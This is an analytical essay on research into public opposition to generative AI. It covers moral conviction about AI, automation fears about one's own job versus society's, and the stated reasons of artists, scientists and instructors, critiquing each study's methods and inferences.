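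Personal use is a strong predictor of attitudes compared with all of these. In the American survey, support for developing AI differed more between people who had and hadn't used a chatbot than between people three points apart in trust in science. The gap between users and non-users was also more than twice the gap between men and women. In Britain, regular use was associated with a larger difference in people's overall opinion of chatbots than being on the extreme right rather than the extreme left. Selection probably inflates the figures for use but can't affect those for gender or age.

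The 11 groups in the World Values Survey accounted for only 0.7 percent of the variation in whether people thought AI was good or bad for humanity. Values are still relevant, because people within a group differ in their values, and some values matter much more in one group than in another. One standard deviation more optimism about science went with a chance of a favorable answer that was 17 percentage points higher among very secular and liberal people, but only 5 points higher among religious people who belonged to many associations.

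## Opposition as moral conviction

General outlooks leave most of the disagreement about AI unexplained, and some of it may come from moral judgments about AI itself. *Genetically Engineered Foods and Moral Absolutism*, a German study, follows earlier psychological research in defining a moral conviction as a belief that something is fundamentally right or wrong. According to *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction*, people treat these convictions as facts that everyone should accept, and they resist weighing them against costs and benefits. When chatbots improve, someone who avoids them because they make mistakes has a reason to reconsider, but someone who thinks a machine should never write a eulogy does not.

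*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper by the psychologists Victória Oldemburgo de Mello, Michael Inzlicht and colleagues, is the most direct test of whether Americans hold such convictions about AI. Its four studies cover news headlines, surveys and a behavioral task. The paper concludes that resistance to AI is partly moral and that practical arguments alone may not overcome it.

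Moral conviction about AI could come from a worldview a person held long before ChatGPT, or from an experience such as losing a translation contract to a machine. An early draft of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* argued that moral attitudes toward AI come first and shape later rationalizations about its effects. But a survey of current attitudes can't show what people thought before they had heard of AI.

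### Moral language in the news

In the headline study, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues measured how far news headlines about AI used moral language, which presents something as right or wrong and not just as useful or useless. The headlines came from the news section of the Corpus of Contemporary American English, a large collection of American texts, for the years 2018 to 2024. Headlines about AI used moral language at a similar level to those about vaccines and genetically modified organisms (GMOs), two technologies already known for attracting moral opposition. In a summary reposted in Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence*, the researchers give a total of 69,890 headlines, only some of which can have been about AI, and rank AI above both other technologies.

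Moral language in news coverage surged after the release of major generative AI products, including ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E, with the sharpest rise within weeks of ChatGPT's launch. Pew's measure of public concern didn't jump until 2023, so the coverage seems to have changed before most people's feelings did. This order is consistent with news coverage influencing opinion, though ChatGPT could have caused both changes at different speeds.

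However, headlines are weak evidence of what the public believes, because editors write them and moral words in a headline needn't express a moral objection to AI. For example, a story about a gang that cloned a grandmother's voice to steal her savings uses moral language to condemn the theft. The comparison with vaccines is also hard to interpret because the period includes the Covid-19 pandemic. Vaccines were bitterly disputed then, but many headlines about them were routine reports on doses and appointments, which could have lowered their average score.

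### Three tests of a moral objection

The surveys are better evidence because researchers put the matter to people directly. Representative samples of Americans gave their attitudes toward several uses of AI, and Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues then looked for three signs that an opponent's objection was moral. The following example shows how these signs would distinguish two hypothetical opponents of AI-generated pictures, one moral and one practical.

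| Test | The moral opponent | The practical opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence insensitivity | Would still object if the benefits were large and the risks small | Would reconsider if illustrators kept their income |
| Quantity insensitivity | Thinks one picture is as wrong as a thousand | Minds a thousand pictures much more than one |
| Universalism | Thinks it is wrong even in a country where everyone accepts it | Thinks it may suit a country with a shortage of illustrators |

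Opposition ranged from 6 to 44 percent, depending on the application. Most opponents showed all three signs of a moral objection.

"Most opponents" can still be a small part of the public. If just over half of the opponents of the application that 44 percent of Americans opposed said that no benefit would change their view, they would make up a little more than 22 percent of the public. If all of them said so, they would make up 44 percent. For the least opposed application, the same calculation gives between 3 and 6 percent. Inzlicht similarly writes that the moralizers are a minority, however loud they are, in his introduction to *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?*, a follow-up essay by Oldemburgo de Mello (2026).

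These figures also depend on how the three tests combine. If 60 percent of opponents met each test, it would still be possible that nobody met all three. Some people are certain to meet all three only when each share is above two-thirds. In practice the answers probably overlap a lot, since a person who thinks AI art is simply wrong would tend to give the moral answer each time. Still, a count of people who met all three tests would estimate moral opposition better than a count for any one of them.

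Chatbots may be an exception. In the early draft, most opponents disregarded risks and benefits for three of the four applications: AI-generated art, AI companions and legal AI. The fourth was evidently chatbots, which the researchers' summary lists alongside the other three. Later drafts report the pattern for opponents in general. If the exception is real, people who object to ordinary chatbots do so on more practical grounds than people who object to AI art or AI romance. That would significantly limit the finding, because chatbots are the form of generative AI that most people encounter.

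### What people say would change their minds

Consequence insensitivity is self-reported. Heterodox Academy's *Can We Think Clearly About AI?* (2026), the announcement of a talk by Inzlicht, goes further and claims that moralization makes a person ignore evidence. To show this, researchers would have to give moral opponents good evidence that an application was safe and useful, and see whether they changed their minds less than practical opponents did. In the three tests, participants only imagine such evidence.

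People may also refuse to imagine a technology with large benefits and hardly any risks. Someone who has read for years that chatbots invent legal cases may not be able to take such a legal chatbot seriously, so they answer about the chatbots they know, and their disbelief looks like moral conviction. Others may want to show how strongly they feel, and "nothing would change my mind" is the strongest answer available. Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues also asked about other technologies, which allows some comparison. A more telling comparison would be with something people oppose for practical reasons, such as a badly planned bypass, because many of its opponents would probably also say that nothing could change their minds.

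The algorithmic-boss experiment gives some reason to doubt these declarations, since positive comments about AI persuaded even skeptics. But nobody had asked those workers the three questions, so only the practical skeptics, not the moral ones, may have changed their minds. An experiment combining the two designs would be fairly cheap and would settle more than another survey.

### One attitude or several

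People who moralized one use of AI tended to moralize the others. Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues tested this with structural equation modeling, which checks how well a proposed set of hidden causes reproduces the correlations between people's answers. They found that a model with a single hidden cause, or latent factor, fitted best. They interpret this factor as a general moral sentiment about AI rather than separate judgments of the risks and benefits of each use.

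People can have a single attitude to AI even though opposition ranges from 6 to 44 percent across applications, because this kind of factor model is built from correlations, which don't depend on averages. An example with three invented people shows how this works.

| Invented opposition score (0–100) | Legal tools | Art | Companions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 | 30 | 50 |
| Ben | 30 | 50 | 70 |
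| Carla | 50 | 70 | 90 |
| Average | 30 | 50 | 70 |

Carla is always the most opposed and Ann the least, so one general attitude fully accounts for the differences between the three people, but not for those between the columns. If a score above 60 counts as opposition, nobody opposes legal tools, one person opposes AI art and two oppose companions. This means people may care a great deal about what AI is used for even when a single factor explains how they differ from each other.

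The researchers also can't determine from the model what the factor is. They call it moralization because their questions were about moral opposition, but people's answers about different applications could be correlated for other reasons. Distrust of the companies that make AI would have this effect, as would a habit of choosing firm answers, since people answered the same kind of question about each application. A practical belief could also have this effect. Someone who thinks language models make things up has the same reason to reject a legal tool, a chatbot and perhaps a companion, even without any moral objection. To rule this out, a study would need to show that the factor remains after controlling for people's general beliefs about AI's reliability, not only their beliefs about each application.

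The claims about this result have become more modest. The early draft took the single factor as support for the idea that moral attitudes come first. A later two-study draft of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* said that initial moral intuitions guide later reasoning. The four-study version says only that the factor indicates a generalized moral sentiment. This is an improvement because the correlations cannot show which attitude came first.

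Both two-study drafts also reported that some individual traits predicted opposition to specific applications, and that some groups were more resistant than others. The summaries of the four-study version omit these findings and focus on the general factor. If a trait predicts opposition to AI companions but not to legal AI, the general sentiment can't fully explain opposition.

### Jobs that people want to keep for humans

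Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard provide independent evidence, though not a replication. They surveyed 2,357 American adults and published the results as a working paper in October 2025. *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, describes the survey. Each person rated a sample of jobs from a list of 940 occupations, once for AI as it was and again for an imagined AI that did the job better and more cheaply than a human.

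The public supported automating 30 percent of the occupations with AI as it was, and 58 percent with the imagined, better-performing AI. So for a large share of jobs, including those of clerks, transportation planners and data entry workers, people said their view depended on how well AI performed.

Better performance did not reduce opposition to AI in a small set of occupations, including clergy, childcare workers and therapists. Friis and Riley also developed a scale of moral repugnance, which measures the sense that using AI in a role is wrong whatever the benefits, and people found AI in these jobs repugnant. In other jobs, moral judgments did not match AI's capabilities. People rejected AI school psychologists and fraud examiners although AI was fairly capable of the work, and they would have accepted AI cashiers before AI was ready to do the job.

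Friis and Riley's figures also show that people can have nonmoral objections to AI even when promised that it will perform better. Under that promise, the public still did not support automating 42 percent of the occupations, but considered only a small subset off limits on principle. Many of the remaining objections may be about unemployment. Someone who opposes AI in accounting because accountants will lose their jobs has more reason to object if the AI is better and cheaper.

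This result and the moralization study can partly be reconciled because they tested different people. Friis and Riley asked everyone, and most people's views were flexible. Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues tested only people who already opposed an application, which leaves out the flexible majority. The bigger difference is in what people object to. Friis and Riley's participants objected to AI in particular roles, most of which involve care or spiritual leadership. Dong, Conway and colleagues found something similar in *Fears about Artificial Intelligence across 20 countries and six domains of application*, where people's fear of AI in an occupation was associated with a mismatch between the psychological traits they thought the work required and those they thought AI could have. Someone who thinks AI lacks warmth, and that nurses need it but tax inspectors don't, could fear an AI nurse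 much more than an AI tax inspector. This suggests that people's judgments about each use matter even if they also have a general feeling about AI.

### Turning down help with grading

In their fourth study, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues tested whether moral objections to AI predict what people do. They invited back people from two of their surveys, 75 and 573 days later, and gave them a grading task in which using AI would benefit them. People who had moralized AI more in the earlier survey used it less. A moralization score one standard deviation higher was associated with 42 percent less use.

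This is the strongest part of the paper. People gave up a benefit in line with what they had said in the survey, in some cases about 19 months earlier, so their answers evidently weren't just talk. Their behavior also partly answers the worry that people exaggerated for effect, because few would keep up an exaggeration for that long if it meant losing a benefit.

This doesn't show that moral conviction caused the refusal. Although the survey came before the grading task, participants had already formed their habits by then. People who had avoided AI for years might have come to disapprove of it partly because they never used it, and then avoided it again during the task. They would also have had less practice with it and might have expected it to help them less. People who morally object to AI presumably also think it works badly. To isolate the effect of moral conviction, researchers would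 have to compare people who think equally poorly of AI's grading but differ in whether they think using it is wrong.

The result helps explain the large gap in opinion between users and non-users of chatbots. If moral opponents turn AI down even when it would help them, many of them will be non-users and will lower that group's average opinion of AI. The gap would then partly reflect who chooses to use chatbots, and encouraging moral opponents to try one might do little to change their views.

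### Whether the objection is unreasonable

Inzlicht thinks moralization hinders clear thinking, and he argues in the announcement of his talk that it leads people to treat a question of fact as already settled. In his introduction to an earlier essay by Oldemburgo de Mello (2026), *AI's Fiercest Critics Are Opting Out of the Conversations That Matters Most*, he describes people who hold strong opinions and sometimes refuse to examine them. He also calls AI a "normal technology" there, so he has his own view of how much alarm it deserves.

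The psychological case for this position draws on Jonathan Haidt's social intuitionist model. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* explains that in this model, quick emotional reactions usually produce moral judgments, and reasoning comes later, mainly to defend them. In experiments, people condemned harmless violations of taboos about food or sex even when they couldn't give a clear reason. The paper argues that AI ethicists are prone to the same mistake and treat too many AI developments as pressing moral problems.

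Consistent with this account, moralizers in the moralization study typically gave practical reasons for their opposition. If benefits wouldn't change their minds, those reasons don't seem to have been the basis for it.

Opponents of generative AI can have more than one reason, and may offer the one that a stranger is most likely to accept. Longer interviews with them provide separate evidence. Practical and moral reasons also overlap. "It puts illustrators out of work" describes a consequence, but for many people it is also a complaint about injustice. A researcher may classify it as a practical reason and then find that the speaker wouldn't accept the job losses in exchange for faster image production. That doesn't show that the speaker is rationalizing, because they may think that convenience for customers doesn't make up for an injustice to illustrators.

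A person can also be unmoved by benefits but still respond to evidence. Suppose someone objects to image generators because companies trained them on artists' work without permission. No amount of benefit would answer that objection, so this person would meet the test of consequence insensitivity. Yet they might drop the objection at once on learning that the artists had agreed and been paid. The test includes no question about what facts would change someone's mind, so Inzlicht's claim that moralizers ignore evidence goes well beyond the survey results.

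Rejecting something regardless of its benefits is not generally irrational. Most people who oppose buying votes would presumably still oppose it if it raised turnout. Philosophers call the view that some acts are wrong whatever their consequences moral absolutism. *Genetically Engineered Foods and Moral Absolutism* describes it as an extreme position and points out that most theories that don't judge acts purely by their consequences still give consequences some weight. An opponent of AI judges can have a carefully reasoned principle, for instance that a defendant is owed a decision by someone who can be held to account. But if they say that no benefit could ever outweigh that principle, they are taking a stricter position than most of these theories require.

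Oldemburgo de Mello accepts part of this. According to Inzlicht's introduction to her August 2026 essay, she criticizes him too, but agrees that an absolute moral objection to AI could be reasonable. She then asks whether it is, given what people know about AI and about how moralization works. This is a better question because it requires looking at particular objections. Someone who objects to AI companions for children and someone who objects to spell-checking with a chatbot might give the same answers on all three tests, but nobody would think their objections were equally well founded.

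Enthusiasm for AI can be a moral conviction too. Someone might believe that slowing down medical AI is wrong because patients will die waiting, and hold to this whatever anyone reports about errors. The three tests detect only moral opposition, so they would miss this person. A mirror-image test would be to ask supporters whether they would still favor an application if its harms turned out to be large. If as many supporters as opponents refused to reconsider, the refusal would be a feature of strong opinions about AI in general, and it would be unfair to attribute it only to opponents.

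## The reasons opponents give: their own lives or society

Most Americans expect AI to take jobs, but far fewer worry that it will take their own. McClain and Park report that in June 2026, 71 percent thought AI would lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64 percent in 2024. When Gallup asked about the next ten years, the figure was 79 percent, up from 73 percent a year earlier. But in the spring, 29 percent of adults told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that they were worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI.

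These figures are weaker evidence than they seem that worry about jobs is mostly sociotropic, or about society rather than oneself. Thirty percent of Annenberg's respondents weren't working and had no job to lose, so the worried share of workers was about 41 percent. Predicting fewer jobs is also compatible with a loss of any size. If AI eliminated one job in ten, everyone who had predicted a loss would be right, but nine in ten workers would also have been right to feel safe. And people can expect fewer jobs without minding, as an employer who wants a smaller payroll would.

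A fairer comparison uses the same question about society and about oneself. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 40 percent of Americans expected AI to have a negative impact on society over the next 20 years, and 31 percent expected a negative impact on themselves. Sixteen percent expected a positive impact on society, and 23 percent expected one on themselves. The gap in negative expectations was nine points, rather than forty or fifty.

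In some polls, people are about as pessimistic about AI's effect on their own lives as about its effect on society. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in March, 55 percent of adults thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. That is close to the 57 percent who called AI bad for society in the October poll by ABC News and its partners. But 47 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents said AI affected their daily lives only a little or not at all, so presumably much of the harm they had in mind had not happened yet.

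### Who fears for their own job

In the same poll, Quinnipiac University asked employed people how concerned they were that AI might make their own jobs obsolete, and asked all adults whether AI would reduce job opportunities in general.

| Group | Concerned about own job % (employed only) | Expect fewer job opportunities % |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 30 | 70 |
| Republicans | 26 | 61 |
| Democrats | 24 | 78 |
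| White-collar workers | 32 | 71 |
| Blue-collar workers | 22 | 73 |
| Four-year college degree | 30 | 73 |
| No four-year degree | 30 | 68 |
| Household income under $50,000 | 30 | 72 |
| Household income over $200,000 | 21 | 63 |
| Men | 23 | 65 |
| Women | 39 | 74 |
| Born 1997–2008 | 26 | 81 |
| Born 1981–1996 | 34 | 71 |
| Born 1965–1980 | 25 | 67 |
| Born 1946–1964 | 35 | 66 |

The margin of error is 4.3 points for all 800 employed people and larger for each group, so most gaps of less than ten points in the first column could be due to chance.

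Democrats were 17 points more likely than Republicans to expect fewer jobs, but no more likely to fear for their own. Politics seems to affect how people see the economy more than how they see their own workplace. However, Annenberg's spring survey found a 17-point party gap in personal worry among people with jobs. Its question also covered reduced hours, and it counted independents who lean toward a party as members of that party. Neither difference obviously explains such a large gap, so it is unclear how much personal fear varies by party.

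White-collar workers were somewhat more worried about their own jobs than blue-collar workers were. The difference is clearer among those who were not concerned at all, who made up 60 percent of blue-collar workers and 41 percent of white-collar workers. This makes sense because generative AI is better at office work than at manual work. But both groups were equally likely to expect fewer jobs in general. An electrician who feels safe and still predicts job losses is mostly thinking of other people, so this is the best evidence of sociotropic concern in these polls. It is imperfect because the electrician might also expect laid-off office workers to stop hiring electricians, or to become electricians and compete for the same work.

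Education made no difference to personal worry. Income made little difference except in the richest group, which was the least worried. Yet 62 percent of that group used AI at work, compared with 11 percent of people in the poorest households. Strong worry was more closely related to income, with the share who were very concerned falling from 14 percent in the poorest group to 6 percent in the richest. The widest gap in the table's first column is between women and men, perhaps because women hold more of the clerical jobs that AI threatens.

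The youngest adults were the most likely to expect fewer jobs, but young workers weren't especially worried about the ones they had. In Annenberg's spring survey, about a third of workers under 30 were worried about their jobs or hours, compared with almost half of those aged 30 to 49. Young people's pessimism could be about society, or it could be about their own future jobs, which the question didn't cover. For example, a 22-year-old who works in a café while training as an illustrator has good reason to worry about finding illustration work, even if the café job is safe.

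Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of employed Americans concerned that AI might make their own jobs obsolete rose from 21 to 30 percent, and the share of adults expecting fewer job opportunities rose from 56 to 70 percent.

Before ChatGPT, people in both the United States and Germany worried more about overall employment than about their own jobs. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) surveyed people in the two countries for a paper first released in July 2022. Most saw digital technology and automation as a major threat to overall employment, while a quarter were concerned about their own prospects. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed a larger sample of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. They also found widespread pessimism about what AI and automation will do to the labor market, along with limited knowledge of the subject.

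### Warning people about automation

If fear for jobs shapes people's views on policy, warning them about automation should change those views. The political scientist Baobao Zhang tested this in three experiments for *No Rage Against the Machines*. Many Americans blame trade and immigration for lost jobs, and Zhang gave some of them evidence that automation was the greater threat. They took in the information, but according to Berkman Klein Center's *No rage against machines* (2019), it neither reduced opposition to globalization nor increased support for policies to prepare workers for new technology. Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) reports that opposition to immigration did not fall either.

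Zhang and Anil Menon later got a similar result with warnings about AI. In March 2024, they randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses, with the change arriving in 2026, 2030 or 2060. The fourth group read no timeline. UC Merced's summary of the results, *Future Shock or Future Shrug* (2025), reports that the three warnings taken together raised concern about unemployment but did not change support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining.

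According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), the 2060 warning significantly raised worry about job loss but warnings with nearer dates did not, perhaps because people found the 2060 warning more believable than a forecast of disruption within two years.

One possible explanation for these results is that the usual policy questions don't cover the policies that worried workers want. *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences* (Gallego, Kuo and colleagues, 2022), a study of Spanish workers, found that those concerned about technology wanted to slow it down, but found little evidence that they wanted more compensation for people who lose out. In the American and Canadian survey reported in *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, people who saw AI as a threat preferred policies that delay job losses to policies that help workers adapt. A poll limited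 to benefits and retraining would miss these preferences. But Menon and Zhang did ask about limiting automation, so their result needs another explanation.

Some experiments have found an effect. In *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, Golin and Rauh conclude that workers' policy preferences change with how likely they think they are to lose their jobs to automation. A column about the study, reposted on Naked Capitalism as *Workers' Responses to the Threat of Automation* (2023), reports that fear made workers want higher taxes and more redistribution, and plan to join a union rather than learn new skills or change occupation. Workers in food preparation and transportation were among the most afraid, on average putting their chance of losing their job at nearly one half. These workers aren't the most exposed to chatbots, so the result may not apply to generative AI.

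These findings may differ because Golin and Rauh studied workers' estimates of their own risk, whereas Menon and Zhang's warnings described losses across many professions. If so, self-interest affects policy views only when people believe the threat applies to them, and general news about AI and jobs rarely persuades them that it does.

An average can also show no change when people react in opposite ways. Arntz and colleagues gave some people scientific information about automation's likely effects on the labor market, which reduced their concerns. But its effect on their policy preferences depended on their existing beliefs about the future of work, and some people moved in opposite directions.

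People can want social protection without fearing for themselves. When Haslberger and colleagues encouraged British participants to use ChatGPT, the participants became more supportive of progressive social policy but felt no greater risk to their own jobs.

People who oppose AI out of self-interest may also be wrong about what harmed them. *Misattributed blame*, a paper on attitudes toward globalization, argues that people who lose out economically often blame the wrong cause, and then demand policies that do little for them. For example, a clerk replaced by software might campaign against imports. Others could make the opposite mistake and oppose AI because they lost their jobs and wrongly blame it.

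People's own interests can also give them reasons to support AI. Green, Grant and colleagues (2025), in *Linking artificial intelligence job exposure to expectations*, asked a representative British sample about opportunities from AI as well as risks, because the two might affect political attitudes differently. A worker who expects AI both to threaten their job and to raise their pay has reasons to oppose it and to support it, and a poll with questions only about risk would miss the reason for support.

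Large job losses would provide a stronger test. Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* predicts a real backlash if unemployment rises by two percentage points and the public has a clear story that AI is to blame. But the backlash alone wouldn't show that self-interest caused it, because people with secure jobs would hear the same story. Researchers would have to check whether opposition rose more among people who had lost work than among their neighbors who hadn't.

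### What artists, scientists and teachers say

Poll respondents mostly choose from a list of answers, but interviews and written comments let people give reasons in their own words. Three American studies of generative AI have collected such responses from groups with many skeptics.

For *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender*, Taylor, Mire and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 queer artists between March and May 2024. They recruited the artists through a web form shared on Reddit and Twitter. The form invited both positive and negative views, but nine of the 15 disliked generative AI and only two liked it. Eight had never used it. The median age was 26 among the artists who gave their age, and only one artist made a living mainly from art.

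*A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (O'Brien, Parker and colleagues, 2025) covered 868 scientists who write programs for their research. The researchers recruited them in July and August 2025 through professional newsletters, online groups and an email to research staff at the University of Michigan. They asked scientists who had never tried generative AI for programming, or had given it up, to explain why, and 210 wrote an answer.

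*Understanding the Practices, Perceptions, and (Dis)Trust of Generative AI among Instructors* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 178 instructors at one university, conducted in March 2024 after the provost's office emailed about 1,000 faculty members. The instructors wrote about their concerns and their good and bad experiences with generative AI in teaching.

| Reason | Artists | Scientists | Instructors |
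|---|---|---|---|
| Use of work without consent | Companies trained models on art without asking | Training is theft or breaks copyright | Models copied work by the university's own faculty |
| Environmental cost | Not a main theme | Energy use and climate | Energy and water use |
| Corporate power | Companies cut artists out to save money | AI companies behave immorally | Companies exploit the workers who help train models |
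| Loss of skill | Users skip the process that makes art worthwhile | They won't learn to program properly | Students won't learn to write or think |
| Poor output | Results look cheap | Code has bugs and takes time to fix | Essays repeat each other and cite invented sources |
| Threat to income | Other artists lose work | Not a main theme | Not a main theme, though some expect larger classes |

None of these groups resembles the general public, and people with strong feelings were probably the most likely to respond. Focus groups or citizens' panels drawn from the whole population would better show how widely people share these reasons. The scientists were explaining why they didn't use AI for one kind of work. They weren't all opponents of AI, and some may like it for everything else.

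The table also shows that reasons on the same subject can concern either the speaker or society, so sorting them by subject doesn't separate the two. The scientists who mention loss of skill worry about their own skills, while the instructors worry about their students'. One artist feared that a company had copied photos of their art from a forgotten blog. Another, who had never used generative AI, refused to use it on behalf of everyone whose work the models had copied.

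Only O'Brien and colleagues counted how often each reason came up. The most common were ethical concerns and a wish to develop or keep one's own programming ability (45 answers each), followed by having no need for the tools (42), finding them inefficient (41) and finding them inaccurate (40). Answers could include several reasons, but 165 of the 210 scientists, nearly four in five, raised no ethical concern and mostly described their own work. Losing income to AI wasn't among the 15 main reasons.

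Of the 45 scientists with ethical concerns, 25 mentioned the environment and 24 mentioned the AI industry's practices. Some decided that saving a little time wasn't worth the harm. They gave up a benefit to themselves because of harm that falls mostly on others, which is a sociotropic reason in the strict sense.

The artists mostly worried about other people's income. Few of them earned much from art, but they often mentioned illustrators, writers and actors who did. One thought managers would use AI to demand in two days what used to take a week. Several didn't mind people using image generators privately and objected only when someone made money from the results. Two blamed an economy in which artists have to sell their work to live more than they blamed the technology.

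Group interest seems to describe these artists' opposition best. They were defending a group they belong to rather than society as a whole, and several occasionally sold art themselves. Very little of their opposition is self-interest under the narrow definition that Sears and colleagues used, which counts only private material gain and loss. Standard poll questions about "you" and "society" don't cover group interest.

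Distrust of the companies is common among the general public too. Quinnipiac University asked whether the people and organizations leading AI development represent respondents' interests. Five percent of adults said yes, 47 percent said no, and 46 percent didn't know enough to say. This distrust doesn't seem to fade as people learn more, since 64 percent of those who felt they knew a great deal about AI said no, compared with 29 percent of those who felt they knew hardly anything.

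### Experience without use

Artists who have never used an image generator may still know a good deal about how the technology affects artists. One person Taylor and colleagues interviewed had stopped posting art online to keep it out of training data, and now shared it only in person. Another, a science-fiction writer, had seen magazines stop accepting submissions because they were receiving so many machine-written stories. Others described artists whom strangers had wrongly accused of using AI, and friends who recorded themselves drawing to prove the work was theirs.

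People can have all of these experiences of generative AI without using it. A survey that measures only use would miss them, and an analyst might conclude that opposition comes from people without experience.

The instructors' experience came largely through their students. One resented the extra hours of checking whether students had written their own essays. Another had received a project with made-up sources, and a third kept seeing the same stock phrases. Depending on the task, 64 to 76 percent had never used generative AI for teaching, but 83 percent were at least somewhat familiar with the concept.

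Scientists who avoided AI had also usually heard of it, and some had tried it. Only 19 of the 210 answers mentioned unfamiliarity. One scientist was a non-user because they had wasted hours on code from ChatGPT before realizing that it called a function that didn't exist.

This argument has limits. The artist who worried about the old blog could not know whether a company had used it, and most of the lost work the artists described was other people's. Secondhand knowledge can be accurate, but it can also be a rumor repeated within a community. To measure opponents' direct experience, a survey would need to ask whether they have lost a commission, found their work in a training dataset or marked a machine-written essay, as well as how often they use a chatbot.

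Some people seem to oppose generative AI without any experience of it. Lyu and colleagues call it "blind distrust" when people reject the technology with no direct experience of it or no clear reason. One instructor banned generative AI from class while admitting they had no experience with it.

But their main example is less convincing. An instructor who was asked for positive examples of using generative AI replied that there were none and that it didn't belong at the university. The question didn't ask for reasons, so the instructor may have had one without giving it. The instructors with low trust and high distrust were also about as familiar with the concept as respondents overall, averaging 3.86 on a five-point scale compared with 3.96.

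### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

People might dislike AI first and look for reasons afterward. In the study of moral conviction about AI, opponents typically gave practical reasons even though they said no benefit would change their minds. An interviewer can't easily tell whether a reason led to someone's attitude or whether the person thought of it later to defend that attitude, and the person may not know either.

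Some opponents judge AI by rules that they also apply outside it, so it's unlikely that they invented those rules to justify disliking it. Among fan artists, tracing someone else's drawing without permission was already taboo, and one artist compared AI training to tracing. They accepted templates that other artists had drawn for people to copy, and thought that a model trained on art given with consent would be more ethical. An embroiderer accepted machine embroidery, which is faster and cheaper than sewing by hand, because nobody passes it off as handmade.

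A more revealing test would be to remove the supposed cause. Researchers could describe an image generator to two random groups, telling one that every artist in the training data had agreed and been paid. If lack of consent is the real reason, opposition should fall more among people who gave that reason than among people who gave others. The interviews suggest the results would be mixed. One artist said that consent would make AI "a lot more ethical" but still worried about what people would make with it, and the artist with the old blog didn't trust companies to respect a refusal.

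Experiments on jobs and the environment have already tried something similar, giving people more reason to worry instead of less. Menon and Zhang's warnings raised concern about unemployment without changing the policies people wanted. In Brodeur and colleagues' experiment, bad news about electricity use made people much more negative about AI's effect on the environment but hardly raised support for stricter rules. If these worries were the main source of people's policy views, strengthening them should have changed those views more. The worries could still be sincere. Seven in ten Americans already expect job losses, so one more warning may add little, and people can worry about a problem without believing that a particular policy would solve it.

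Whether opposition to data centers appears to be about people's own lives or about society can depend heavily on the method used to study it. Quinnipiac University gave opponents of a local data center three possible reasons. Seventy-two percent chose electricity costs, 64 percent water use and 41 percent noise, so their objections seem to concern their own bills and neighborhoods. But in Gallup's survey the same month, opposition was tied much more closely to worry about the environment than to worry about energy. Quinnipiac's list included nothing about AI itself or the companies behind it, so respondents may have picked electricity costs because it was the most sensible reason offered.

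Repeated interviews would help, because they show whether people's stated reasons came before their opposition. If people start worrying about AI's water use some months before they turn against AI, the worry could well be a cause, but if they start worrying afterward, it looks more like a justification. For some people it will probably be both. Someone who dislikes chatbots for no clear reason, for example, may read more about data centers than other people do and find a better reason to oppose AI.
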